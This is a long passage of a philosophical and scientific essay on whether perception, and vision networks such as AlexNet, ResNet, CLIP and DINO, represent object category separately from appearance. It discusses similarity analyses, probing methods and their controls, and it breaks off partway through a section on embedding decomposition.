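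Quilty-Dunn answers with an experiment by Mitroff, Scholl and Wynn (2005), in which two objects moved towards each other and then apart, so they could have either bounced off or streamed through each other. Participants judged that the objects had streamed through each other, but the preview benefit appeared where it would be expected if they had bounced. Quilty-Dunn infers that object files come from perceptual processes that operate independently of judgement, because otherwise the benefit should have matched what participants judged.

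This is good evidence that tracking is perceptual, but it doesn't show where the category comes from. An automatic tracking process could carry along a label that a later process had attached. A more direct test would combine the ambiguous motion with a change from a word to a picture.

Quilty-Dunn, in *Remnants of Perception*, adds an argument from speed. Going from a symbol such as "dog" to a mental image takes about 1.5 seconds, according to a figure Block cites. If storing a percept in working memory also required a change of format, it should be slow too. But Vogel and colleagues (2006) found that people needed only about 50 milliseconds to store each additional coloured square. The comparison isn't exact, since going from an image to a symbol might be faster than the reverse.

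The contents of working memory also influence what people see. Hein and colleagues (2021) alternated displays of coloured objects that could appear to move in two ways. When participants were remembering a colour for an unrelated task, they tended to see the motion that matched objects of that colour across displays. Block treats apparent motion as a perceptual effect, so this result makes his sharp boundary between perception and working memory harder to maintain. But the remembered property was a colour, so Block could hold that picture-like contents pass quickly between vision and memory while category labels form more slowly. Quilty-Dunn knows of no direct test of this proposal, but he cites Howe (2017), who found that people need to see an image for about 35 milliseconds to categorise it, roughly as long as they need to detect a colour or an orientation.

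Eye movement experiments give better evidence about categories. Gordon and Vollmer (2010) showed people two objects, one above and one below the point they were looking at, and replaced them with a single object while their eyes were moving. People named that object faster if it had been on the same side before. Changing its colour reduced this gain for objects with a characteristic colour, such as bananas, but not for objects without one, such as buckets. Quilty-Dunn concludes that the memory connecting one glance to the next contains the category explicitly, and argues that vision needs this memory to keep the scene stable. The study is evidence that vision uses categories, but the category affects how vision uses colour, so the study doesn't show people holding a category without its appearance.

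All these results are compatible with Burge's computation claim, because participants still recognised the cat from its shape and read "apple" from the shapes of its letters. But they are evidence against the claim that one vehicle carries both category and appearance. Block's reply would save that claim, but Burge can't easily adopt it, because he writes in a 2007 commentary that Quilty-Dunn quotes that working memory's "primary function" is "to preserve perception already formed". If so, finding that working memory holds category separately is some evidence that perception does too.

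### Do image classifiers have anything like object files?

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that convolutional networks trained to classify images can match human performance without working the way human vision does. They think humans use a language-like format for abilities such as tracking objects and representing relations between them, and they find little sign of those abilities in these networks. They cite Baker and colleagues (2020), who trained AlexNet and two other networks to distinguish circles from squares. The networks classified circles made of jagged edges as squares and squares made of round curves as circles, so they were relying on local contours rather than overall shape. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also cite Nonaka and colleagues (2021), who compared 29 networks and found that the better classifiers tended to be less similar to the hierarchy of human visual areas.

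The argument doesn't establish a general limit on networks, and its authors don't claim one. They allow that vision transformers might do better, that a network could implement a language of thought, and that networks trained to track multiple objects do so much better than classifiers do. Much of their evidence concerns older convolutional models, so it may not apply to later systems such as DINOv3. A network without object files could still have a consistent direction for "cat" that applies to the whole image. The failures with circles and squares show that the networks computed categories from the wrong aspects of appearance, not that they mixed category and appearance in a single code.

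Westfall (2023), in *Toward biologically plausible artificial vision*, replies that image classifiers are the wrong comparison, because biological vision probably did not evolve only to classify images. He proposes studying agents that learn through rewards while moving around simulated three-dimensional environments. Some of these agents are rewarded for finding something new. But if novelty depends on pixels, an agent can earn rewards by looking at the same thing from another angle. Tam and colleagues (2022) and Mu and colleagues (2022) therefore used language to define novelty by more abstract categories. Their agents did better on many tasks, especially those involving relations, such as putting an object on a tray.

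Westfall regards this as indirect support for a language of thought in humans, though he warns that similar performance can have different causes and that it is easy to exaggerate how much the agents resemble humans. The support is very indirect, because the researchers gave the agents measures of novelty derived from language. The improvement shows that such measures help an agent explore, but not that its visual system developed a separate symbol for "cup". Training on language doesn't guarantee a language-like format either. CLIP's image vectors, for example, need not have separate parts for "cup", "on" and "tray".

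## What do models respond to when category and appearance are varied separately?

Image classifiers respond to an object's shape from their earliest layers, but to its category mainly in the last few. Researchers found this with images in which shape and category vary independently, such as a round animal, a long animal, a round tool and a long tool. The human visual cortex shows a similar progression from shape to category. But when an object is made to look like an animal, such as a cow-shaped mug, high-level visual cortex groups it with the animal, whereas networks group it with other objects.

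### Why ordinary photographs can't settle the question

If a network gives similar embeddings to two photographs of cats, it might be responding to their category, or to the fur, pointed ears and outline that most photographed cats share. Bracci and Op de Beeck, in *Dissociations and associations between shape and category representations* (2016), describe the same problem in brain research. Faces are round and bodies are long, and most animals have four legs, a face and rounded contours, unlike most man-made things. Researchers often check afterwards whether a computer model of simple visual features can explain an apparent effect of category. But no such model captures visual features fully, so any effect it can't explain could still come from a feature it missed.

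In *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2016) asked people to describe 96 photographs by category ("mammal", "animal") and by visible features ("tail", "circular", "green"). They used 114 category descriptions and 120 feature descriptions to predict activity in four volunteers' inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area. The two sets of descriptions did about equally well, and combining them brought no significant improvement, which shows how much they overlap. The researchers suggest that this area uses features that help to distinguish categories. That may be right, but we can't tell from these photographs whether the area also represents category beyond those features.

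Even simple features carry some category information. According to *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization*, people can tell animals from objects better than chance when an image retains only some low- and mid-level features. Appearance can also be mistaken for finer category distinctions. *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* reports that the visual cortex arranges animals by how closely they resemble a human face or body, which can look like a scale from less to more animate.

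### Comparing tables of dissimilarities

Most of the experiments below use representational similarity analysis, which can compare a network with the brain even though nobody knows which units correspond to which patches of cortex. Researchers record each system's response to each image as a list of numbers. They then calculate the dissimilarity of each pair of images within a system, usually as 1 minus the correlation between the two lists, so identical responses score 0, uncorrelated responses 1 and opposite responses 2. Finally, they test whether pairs that are dissimilar in one system are also dissimilar in another, or in people's judgments.

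This example uses two blob-like objects (a guinea pig and a squash) and two bar-like ones (a slug and a wooden spoon). The shape model gives 0 to pairs with the same shape and 1 to the others, and the category model does the same according to whether the two objects are both animals or both non-animals. The numbers for the network are invented.

| Pair | Shape model | Category model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
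| Guinea pig and squash | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Slug and wooden spoon | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Guinea pig and slug | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Squash and wooden spoon | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Guinea pig and wooden spoon | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Slug and squash | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The network's column has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the shape model and exactly 0 with the category model. Yet category does affect this network. Among pairs that differ in shape, dissimilarity rises from 0.6 to 0.8 when the pair also differs in category. The correlation with category is 0 partly because shape has a stronger effect, and partly because in such a small set every pair with the same shape differs in category. Controlling for shape with a partial correlation gives a value of 1 for category. Larger sets reduce the second problem, but a strong effect of shape can still hide a weak effect of category, especially in noisy data.

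### Crossing shape with category

Bracci and Op de Beeck assembled 54 greyscale photographs of minerals, animals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports equipment and tools. Each of the six categories appears once in each of nine shape types, so knowing an object's shape type doesn't help in guessing its category. Sixteen people arranged the images by shape and by category, and the two arrangements were essentially uncorrelated (−0.01). Other volunteers then judged, while being scanned, whether each object was larger or smaller in real life than the one before. The analysis included 14 of these volunteers.

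Activity in early visual areas followed the shape judgments but not the category judgments. Activity in object-, face- and body-selective regions of the high-level visual cortex followed both, and activity in some parietal and prefrontal regions followed only category. The category information in high-level visual regions mainly distinguished animate from inanimate things, while in the parietal and prefrontal regions it mainly distinguished things people use in an action, such as tools and musical instruments, from things like minerals and animals.

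Shape information also changed along the way. Regions towards the back of the brain followed the overlap between silhouettes, so they distinguished an upright long object from a horizontal one. Regions further forward followed perceived shape and grouped long objects together whatever their orientation. The regions that favoured perceived shape most strongly also carried the most category information, with a correlation of 0.74 across 12 regions. In these data, neither shape nor category reduces to the other, but the cortex doesn't seem to process them in isolation. *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex* (Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen, 2016) also suggests that the two may coexist in the more forward parts of the visual system.

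In *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues showed the same 54 images to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet), VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet50. They also used a second set of 32 images, in which both animals and non-animals came in bar-like and blob-like shapes. They checked both sets by giving a simple classifier only a coarse description of each image. The classifier identified the shape group with 69% accuracy in the larger set and 87.5% in the smaller one, but did worse than chance on category in both.

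In most cases, the match with people's shape judgments was already significant in a network's first layer. The match with their category judgments was near or below the significance threshold in most layers, then rose in the last few and peaked in the final one. This happened in all four networks, although they range from 8 to about 50 layers.

Shape still mattered in the final layer. For the 54 images, CaffeNet's final layer had a correlation of 0.36 with the shape judgments and 0.24 with the category judgments. ResNet50's correlation was slightly higher for category (0.37) than for shape (0.32). For the smaller set, CaffeNet's difference was larger, with 0.60 for shape and 0.37 for category.

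Training directly rewards category in CaffeNet's final layer, which computes a score for each ImageNet class, so the late peak is not very surprising. But training doesn't directly reward grouping guitars with flutes, because the labels don't include "musical instrument". Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that GoogLeNet separated natural from man-made objects almost perfectly, although its training classes included only 23 of the 54 objects. They speculate that related objects often appear in the same photographs, which might teach a network to associate them.

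Zeman and colleagues found that objects of the same category have similar representations even where shape can't explain the similarity. They conclude that the networks represent category independently of shape. This doesn't mean that category and shape lie along perpendicular directions, because a correlation between tables of dissimilarities doesn't measure the angle between those directions.

The networks process images in the same order as the brain. In every network, and for both sets of images, the primary visual cortex best matched an earlier layer than did the front of the high-level ventral cortex, which always best matched the final layer. How deep in the network the primary visual cortex's best match fell varied, however. It was the third of eight layers in CaffeNet, but around layers 44 to 47 in ResNet50.

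### How separate are shape and category in these images?

The 54 images may not separate shape from category completely. Kubilius and colleagues also gave the networks silhouettes of the objects, and the correlations with category judgments were about as high as before. A silhouette has no fur, shading or surface texture, so the networks must have got the category information from the outline. The nine shape types group outlines only roughly. An owl and a bunch of grapes, for example, belong to the same type, but their edges differ in detail.

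This matters for Burge's argument because outline details that animals share could be part of a generic animal-shape in his sense. The crossed images show that the networks respond to more than coarse shape, but the networks may still use finer details of shape to respond to category, and the silhouettes suggest that they do.

### Mugs that look like cows

Objects that look like animals provide a different test, because their appearance suggests the wrong category. Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, compared real animals, ordinary objects and lookalikes such as a cow-shaped mug. A system that responds to category should treat the mug like other mugs, while one that responds to animal appearance should treat it like a cow. In the high-level ventral cortex, lookalikes produced activity similar to that for real animals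 and unlike that for other objects in their category. The neural networks instead matched people's explicit judgments about which things are animate.

The experiment varies animal appearance separately from category, but other aspects of appearance still vary with category. A cow-shaped mug, for example, may have a handle and the shine of glazed ceramic, and a network could use these to group it with other objects. The results therefore don't establish that networks keep category and appearance apart better than the visual cortex does.

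People know that the mug isn't alive, so the animal-like response can't be all the brain computes. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) used scalp electrodes to track the response over time. Early activity for lookalikes closely resembled activity for animals, and signals of the lookalikes' true identity were weaker and appeared later. The researchers take the early effect as strong evidence that the bias arises in the first pass through the visual system, not from later feedback.

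Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, tried to give networks the same bias. They tested AlexNet on 33 animals, 33 objects and 33 lookalikes, and compared its final layer with two idealised tables of dissimilarities. The correlation was 0.60 with the table that grouped lookalikes with objects and 0.07 with the table that grouped them with animals. They then retrained the last two layers to put lookalikes and animals in one class and ordinary objects in another. The correlation with the first table fell to 0.16, and the correlation with the second rose to 0.57.

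Retraining also raised the network's correlation with the front of the high-level ventral cortex from 0.08 to 0.18, a clear improvement but still a weak match. The reversal is unsurprising at the final layer, because after retraining that layer had only two outputs, one for each class. The layer before it showed the same trend more weakly.

Other kinds of training didn't produce the animal bias. When the researchers trained AlexNet to distinguish animals from objects using no lookalikes, it still grouped lookalikes with objects, by 0.53 to 0.03. Training on faces and bodies gave much the same result. A preference for shape over texture, more natural categories, recurrent connections and language-informed processing didn't produce the bias either. The researchers suggest that people acquire it by encountering toys and other lookalikes that they learn to treat as animals. Training a network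 to treat lookalikes as animals is enough to create the bias, but this doesn't show that children acquire it in the same way.

### Outline against texture

The failure of the shape-over-texture training is somewhat surprising, because reliance on texture is probably the best-known difference between image classifiers and people. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated it in 2019 with images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly answered "cat", but convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly answered "elephant". Researchers call this preference texture bias. Zeman and colleagues describe it as a heavier reliance on local shape information. Texture and local shape are hard to distinguish, since the creases in elephant skin are also small shapes.

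Such a test shows which cue determines the network's answer when shape and texture conflict, but not how much the other cue contributes. A network that gave texture a weight of 0.51 and shape a weight of 0.49 could classify every image by texture, just as a network that ignored shape would. The test also doesn't set category against appearance, because "cat" and "elephant" are both categories, and the network infers either one from some aspect of the image's appearance.

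Removing cues avoids forcing a model to choose between them. Kubilius and colleagues tested three convolutional networks on coloured drawings, greyscale versions and silhouettes of 61 everyday objects. The networks named about 80–90% of the coloured drawings correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15% without colour and by a further 30% for silhouettes, but remained far above chance. People also did worst on silhouettes, though they did better than the networks. The networks could therefore recognise many objects by outline alone, although other cues helped.

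The networks also represented shape fairly abstractly. In another experiment, Kubilius and colleagues used nine invented shapes that varied in overall proportions and in whether they were spiky, smooth or made of cubes. People group these shapes by whether they are spiky, smooth or made of cubes, and the upper layers of the networks tended to do the same. Simpler computer models mostly grouped them by proportions. A network that classifies by texture when texture and shape conflict can therefore still represent shape in quite some detail.

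Bracci and Op de Beeck write in their review that training networks to use global shape makes them somewhat more similar to human vision, but they judge many improvements of this sort to be relatively small. The lookalike experiment fits that judgment, since relying more on shape did not make AlexNet group cow-shaped mugs with cows.

### The same parts in a different arrangement

A network could also recognise an object's parts without registering how they fit together. Researchers test for this by scrambling images, which keeps many local features but destroys their arrangement. Jozwik and colleagues cite an earlier finding that moderately scrambled objects activate the human inferior temporal cortex almost as strongly as intact ones. This suggests that the area responds largely to features of intermediate complexity rather than to whole objects. The review *Representational geometry* also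 reports that activity in higher regions of the ventral visual stream best reflects how similar people find textures such as metal, wood, glass and fur.

The effect of scrambling varies with where it is measured and with the kind of scrambling. Bougou, Vanhoyland and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category*, recorded from electrodes in the lateral occipital complex, a region of human cortex that responds strongly to shape. They found significantly stronger responses to intact objects than to scrambled ones at all four recording sites. However, the strength of a response is a crude measure of what it represents, because an area could respond equally strongly to an intact cat and a scrambled one while producing different patterns of activity for the two.

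Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding test in *When Models See Wholes*. They built pairs of images that show different objects but contain exactly the same small patches, arranged differently. A network that only counts patches could not distinguish the two images. They score each model on whether it classifies both images in a pair correctly, because a model could get one right by favoring whichever object the patches suggest.

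They tested 86 models and found that ability varied widely. Vision transformers trained with self-supervision or on images and language did well. Convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on category labels did badly, even when their ordinary accuracy matched that of the successful models. AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet50, the models in the older experiments, all learned from category labels, and their weakness on arrangement doesn't extend to all modern vision models. The transformer architecture alone doesn't explain the difference, since transformers appear in both groups.

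Doshi and colleagues also looked inside the successful models and found that the deeper layers retained information about where each patch belongs, while attention added information from distant parts of the image to the representation of each patch's content. When they removed these contextual influences from the middle layers, the models' scores fell sharply. This shows that the models' performance depends on this process, which a correlation alone could not show.

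These models still use appearance to recognise the object, since the arrangement of parts is an aspect of shape. Damaging information about how the parts fit together impaired the models' category judgments, as the computation claim predicts for networks. This is little evidence about whether the category representation they produce is separate from their representation of shape.

### When the weaker cue is still present

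All these experiments are better at identifying the cue that dominates a response than at ruling out the others. Kubilius and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. Even a very simple model contains enough information for a classifier to learn to sort the nine invented shapes into spiky, smooth and cube-like groups, but that information isn't dominant, since the similarities within the model don't match human perception.

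Bougou and colleagues found a similar gap in the human brain using the same 54 photographs that cross shape with category. They recorded from four 96-electrode arrays in three people undergoing monitoring for epilepsy. In all four arrays, the dissimilarities correlated with people's shape judgments, at 0.10 to 0.20. None of the correlations with category judgments was above 0.03 or statistically significant. The recordings best matched the intermediate layers of VGG-19 and ResNet-50, as one would expect for a region dominated by shape.

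Of the 237 individual recording sites that responded to the images, 39 were selective for shape alone, only 8 for category alone, and 114 for particular combinations of the two. One site, for example, responded more strongly to a bunch of grapes than to other objects of the same shape type. These 114 sites resemble the interacting code for cats and dogs, in which the effect of category depends on appearance. The researchers caution that some of these responses may reflect small differences in contour or texture within a shape type. Even so, a linear classifier could read category from all four arrays, including when the researchers trained it on some shape types and tested it on others.

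The lookalike experiment gives a reason to expect the same in networks. After Duyck and colleagues retrained only AlexNet's last two layers, the network grouped test images of lookalikes with animals. So the earlier layers must already have contained information that distinguishes a cow-shaped mug from an ordinary one, even though the original network grouped both with objects.

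## What does it show that a probe can read the category?

A linear probe that reads an object's category from an embedding shows that a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers can distinguish cats from dogs, at least for images like those in the test. The same embedding may still reveal whether the cat is furry, where it is and how large it is. Some of these properties are easier to read from a network's deeper layers than from its early ones. The network also may never use the information the probe reads.

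### How a linear probe works

Researchers freeze the network's weights, run labelled images through the network and save the embeddings from one layer. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, on those embeddings alone. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) describes this procedure for DINOv2 and DINOv3, with a separate probe for each module of each layer. The probe's score is its accuracy on images not used to train it.

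For two categories, the probe computes

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

where the *h*s are the numbers in the embedding, the *w*s are the probe's weights and *b* sets the cut-off. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". With more categories, each has its own weights, and the probe takes the form softmax(*Ah* + *b*), as Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a property that varies by degrees, such as position, researchers fit a linear regression instead.

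*Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* (2025) explains why such a simple readout can work on neurons. If a banana moves across a scene and the neurons' responses change smoothly, the list of responses traces a path that is usually close to a straight line. Projecting a new list of responses onto that line gives the banana's position.

Units in an artificial network also start by computing a weighted sum of their inputs, so a successful probe shows that the next layer could pick out the category in one step if it receives the same numbers.

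### Leaving out the porcelain cat

Suppose the training images contain only fur cats and porcelain dogs. A simple probe's weights point from the average dog towards the average cat, with the cut-off halfway between them. In the perpendicular code, where the fur cat is (1, 1) and the porcelain dog is (−1, −1), the weights are, say, 0.5 and 0.5. The probe scores 1 for the cat and −1 for the dog, so it classifies both correctly. But a porcelain cat, at (1, −1), scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is exactly at the cut-off, so the probe can't classify it.

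Category and texture predicted the label equally well in the training images, so the probe weighted them equally. If texture affected the embedding twice as much, the fur cat would be at (1, 2) and the porcelain cat at (1, −2), and the probe would classify the porcelain cat as a dog. Testing on more fur cats and porcelain dogs would not reveal the problem.

A stronger test is to train the probe on some combinations of category and appearance and test it on the others. The table gives the probe's score for a porcelain cat left out of its training data. In each case, the probe uses the smallest weights that give its training cats a score of 1 and its training dogs a score of −1.

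| Training images | Perpendicular code | Slanted code | Interacting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur cat, porcelain dog | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Fur cat, fur dog | 1 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Fur cat, fur dog, porcelain dog | 1 | 1 | −3 |

A probe trained only on fur animals classifies the porcelain ones correctly in the perpendicular code but not in the slanted one, where porcelain also lowers the first number. There it still scores the porcelain cat (−0.2) above the porcelain dog (−2.2), but it classifies both as dogs. Adding the porcelain dog to the training set lets the probe learn to cancel texture's effect on the score. Its weights then point along (0.8, −0.6), as they would after training on all four images.

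For the interacting code, the probe trained on three images classifies all three correctly but is badly wrong on the fourth. Two weights and a cut-off can fit any labelling of three points that don't lie on one line, so its success on those three is uninformative. Only the test on the fourth image reveals that the effect of category depends on texture.

Bougou and colleagues' classifier for human brain recordings passed a test of this kind across shape types. The banana study trained decoders to read an object's position against one background, then tested them with that background rotated. The decoders did slightly worse as the rotation increased, so the neurons' code for position was nearly independent of the background.

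A probe can pass the test and still rely on some aspect of appearance. One that recognises cats in fur, porcelain and wool may be reading the shape of their ears. Leaving cats with unusual ears out of training and then testing the probe on them would rule out that explanation, but the probe could still be reading the cat's outline. No number of such tests would rule out that it is reading Burge's generic cat-shape.

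### Do deeper layers discard appearance?

One might expect a network that learns to name objects to lose information about their positions, because its later layers combine information from larger and larger regions to recognise an object, such as a plane, anywhere in an image. In the lecture *Deep CNNs and the Ventral Visual Stream*, Yamins (2025) contrasts this expectation with an experiment that he published with Hong, Majaj and DiCarlo in 2016.

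Researchers showed monkeys computer-rendered objects at many positions, sizes and angles, on random backgrounds. They recorded from V4, an intermediate visual area, and from the inferior temporal cortex, and compared both with a model of V1. Linear decoders read category best from the inferior temporal cortex, as expected, but they also read position, size, perimeter, proportions and rotation best from there.

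The inferior temporal cortex also carried more than a trace of information about appearance. The researchers estimated that a decoder would need about 773 recording sites there to match human performance on category, 1,414 on horizontal position and only 163 on the object's proportions.

A convolutional network trained only on categories behaved the same way. Position, size and rotation became easier to read from one layer to the next. Position also became easier to read during training, even though, as Yamins remarks, the goal was for the network to become invariant to position.

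With simple gratings, however, the V1 model estimated position and orientation better than either V4 or the inferior temporal cortex. This is probably because a grating has no clutter around it, so its position can be read from its edges. In a cluttered picture, early units respond to edges everywhere, and locating the plane requires separating it from the background, which also helps in recognising it. The position of an object in a scene may therefore be a higher-level property than the position of an edge.

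Guest and Love (2019), in *Levels of Representation in a Deep Learning Model of Categorization*, report something similar even for very simple properties. Later layers of the convolutional network Inception-v3 represented orientation and spatial frequency (how fine a pattern is) better than earlier layers did, though shape became relatively more important. This fits the declining tolerance to transformations reported in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*.

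Later layers don't contain more information about the image than earlier ones, since each layer computes only from what earlier layers pass on. But a weighted sum can read more of that information from the later layers. The results still support Burge's accompaniment claim as restated for networks, because the layers that best reveal an object's category also reveal a good deal about its appearance.

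### What training strengthens and suppresses

Training does weaken some information about appearance. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify the images by one of these properties, then used linear decoders to read all three from the upper layers. The validation images always included values of the irrelevant properties that were absent from training, such as new shapes for a network trained to classify colours.

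The decoders could read all three properties better than chance even from untrained networks with random weights. Colour was the easiest, followed by shape and then texture. The decoders read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Training a network to classify one property made that property easier to read, unless accuracy was already at ceiling. It made the other two harder to read, but the decoders still read them better than chance.

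In AlexNet, the irrelevant properties also became harder to read towards the output, which seems to conflict with the results for position and size. But the same decline appeared in the untrained network, so learning to ignore these properties can't be the only cause. Hermann and Lampinen also narrowed the later layers to as few as 29 units, which left little room for unneeded detail. And their networks sorted synthetic shapes into seven classes, a much simpler task than recognising objects in clutter.

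Real cats differ from real dogs in several ways at once, so the researchers also tested what happens when two properties predict the label equally well. The trained networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order in which these properties were easiest to read from the untrained networks. The neglected property sometimes became harder to read than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. So the aspects of appearance that survive in an embedding depend partly on how easy they were to read before training, not just on how useful they are for the task.

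### Self-supervised and image-text models

*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) suggests that DINOv2, the self-supervised predecessor of DINOv3, keeps appearance prominent for longer than some other models. The paper tested models on 900 images in nine groups defined by low-level features, including colour warmth and texture complexity, and measured how often an image's nearest neighbours in the embedding space shared one of these features. In the early layers of every model, more than 48% of nearest neighbours did.

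DINOv2 and iGPT, a transformer that learns by predicting pixels, remained strongly sensitive to these features until their late layers. A standard vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, were less sensitive to them. In the late layers of DINOv2 and iGPT, an example image's neighbours all had outdoor backgrounds, mostly grass of a similar texture. ConvNeXt's neighbours also included logs and wooden floorboards.

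Like the tables of dissimilarities, this measure shows only which properties dominate, so a probe might still read colour warmth easily from ConvNeXt.

*What DINO saw* (2026) uses linear probes to predict a patch's horizontal and vertical position from its embedding. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for those no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. CLIP, which was trained on images and captions, scored between −0.06 and 0.12 on three sets of images. The paper reports much lower positional bias for CLIP and some other models than for the DINO models.

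The probe mostly reads the position code that the transformer adds to each patch, because the images were micrographs, textures and random noise, and random noise contains no object to locate. CLIP could lose much of that code and still represent where the cat is, because the arrangement of the cat's parts also carries that information. The result therefore doesn't show that CLIP discards the position of objects.

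### How much of the answer does the probe learn by itself?

A probe with many weights can fit labels that have nothing to do with what the network represents. Given 769 embeddings of 768 numbers each, a linear probe can almost always fit every possible assignment of two labels. With 1,538 embeddings, it can still fit half of them. This is the three-image problem from the interacting code on a larger scale, and it is why high accuracy on the training images is only weak evidence that the network represents the category.

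Testing a probe on new images helps, but not if the same objects reappear in them. Hewitt and Liang studied this problem in ELMo, a language model. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech and, as a control, to predict a fixed label chosen at random for each word. "Cat" might always get label 17. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them.

A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% on parts of speech, but also 92.8% on the random labels. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The more complex probe's slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech may therefore reflect its own capacity to learn rather than anything about ELMo.

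The control can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 points. The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because individual words were easier to identify there.

A similar control for vision could randomly assign 64 rendered objects to a red team and a blue team. If a probe can predict the team of a training object in a new pose as accurately as its category, its success with categories may show only that the embedding identifies individual objects. Testing on new objects would help distinguish the two tasks, because a probe could predict a new object's category but could only guess its randomly assigned team.

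*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but criticises the random-label task. The best way to do that task is to memorise the words and guess the most frequent label for any new one, so the task is quite unlike real language. A low score on it is also less informative than it looks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, says that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This seems too strong for object categories, because cats look more alike than objects that share a random label, and a probe could therefore be highly selective by reading only appearance.

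Untrained networks provide a different control. If a probe reads colour perfectly from a network with random weights, its success on the trained network isn't evidence that the network learned to represent colour. The amount of training data for the probe also matters, because it affects how complex a boundary the probe draws. Cadieu and colleagues therefore measured how precisely they could read category at each level of probe complexity, rather than reporting one accuracy figure.

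### Present but not used

Suppose the next layer reads the slanted code with weights 0.8 and −0.6. Its output for each animal is the same in fur and porcelain, so it doesn't use texture. But dividing the code's second number by 0.8 gives 1 for both fur animals and −1 for both porcelain ones, so a probe could read texture perfectly even though texture doesn't affect how the network classifies the animal.

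Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of 32 ones and zeros. One half of each string contained an easy clue to the label, and the other half contained a difficult one. When one of the clues was useless for predicting the label, decoders could still read a single digit from that clue's half of the string with about 80% accuracy.

Hermann and Lampinen cite an earlier result that a probe can read shape more easily than texture from the convolutional layers of a network trained on ImageNet. Yet when the two conflict, as with the cat in elephant skin, networks of this kind mostly follow texture. The probe result alone would have suggested that they follow shape.

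How strongly a network represents a property also doesn't reliably indicate how much the network uses it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to report two facts about a string of digits, through separate outputs. The easy one was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new strings.

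The researchers then did the reverse of probing, predicting the network's activations from each fact and measuring how much of the variance it explained. In the second-to-last layer, the easy fact explained far more than the hard one. A plot of the activations along the two directions with the most variance showed two clusters defined entirely by the easy fact, although the network was computing both. Teaching the network the hard fact first narrowed the gap, so how strongly a fact is represented also depends on when the network learns it.

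The same could happen with category and appearance. If colour is easier to compute than category, it might dominate an embedding even when the embedding serves both equally well. It would then also dominate a probe trained on images where colour and category are correlated. To find out whether the network uses a property, researchers have to change the embedding and see whether the output changes.

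### When a probe fails

A failed linear probe shows less than a successful one. No linear probe trained on all four animals can read the category from the interacting code, even though multiplying the code's two numbers gives the category exactly. A probe can also fail because it had too few training images, or because the researchers averaged the patch vectors and lost information that the patches held separately.

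If the probe had enough data, its failure shows that no weighted sum of those numbers gives the category reliably. So no single unit whose only input is those numbers could pick out the category in one step. The network could still do it over several layers, as it must when it starts from pixels.

A negative result is more convincing when more powerful decoders also fail. Hermann and Lampinen, in their experiment with strings of digits, could read the difficult clue reliably only from networks that relied on it. On the other networks, nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones, which suggests that those networks had not computed the clue at all, even though the digits that made it up were still partly readable.

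Negative results matter most for the claim that a network represents category without appearance, because that claim requires every probe for appearance to fail. A convincing case would need failures from several kinds of decoder, each of which can decode the same appearance property from an earlier layer on the same images. Otherwise, the probes might fail because of the decoders' limitations, even if the layer still contains information about appearance.

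## Do category and appearance lie along different directions?

Category and appearance lie along partly different directions in current vision models. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models and found that different properties of an image tend to shift the embedding in nearly perpendicular directions. But adding one fixed shift per property reproduced only about half of the variation they measured. They also proved that, under idealised conditions, simple classifiers trained on some combinations of properties can work on all the others only if the shifts are exactly additive and perpendicular.

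### Splitting an embedding into parts

Suppose we have many photographs of each of the four animals in the cat-and-dog example. We average the embeddings for each animal, which gives a table with four entries, and then write each entry as a sum of four vectors:

*z*(cat, fur) = *m* + *C*(cat) + *A*(fur) + *I*(cat, fur)

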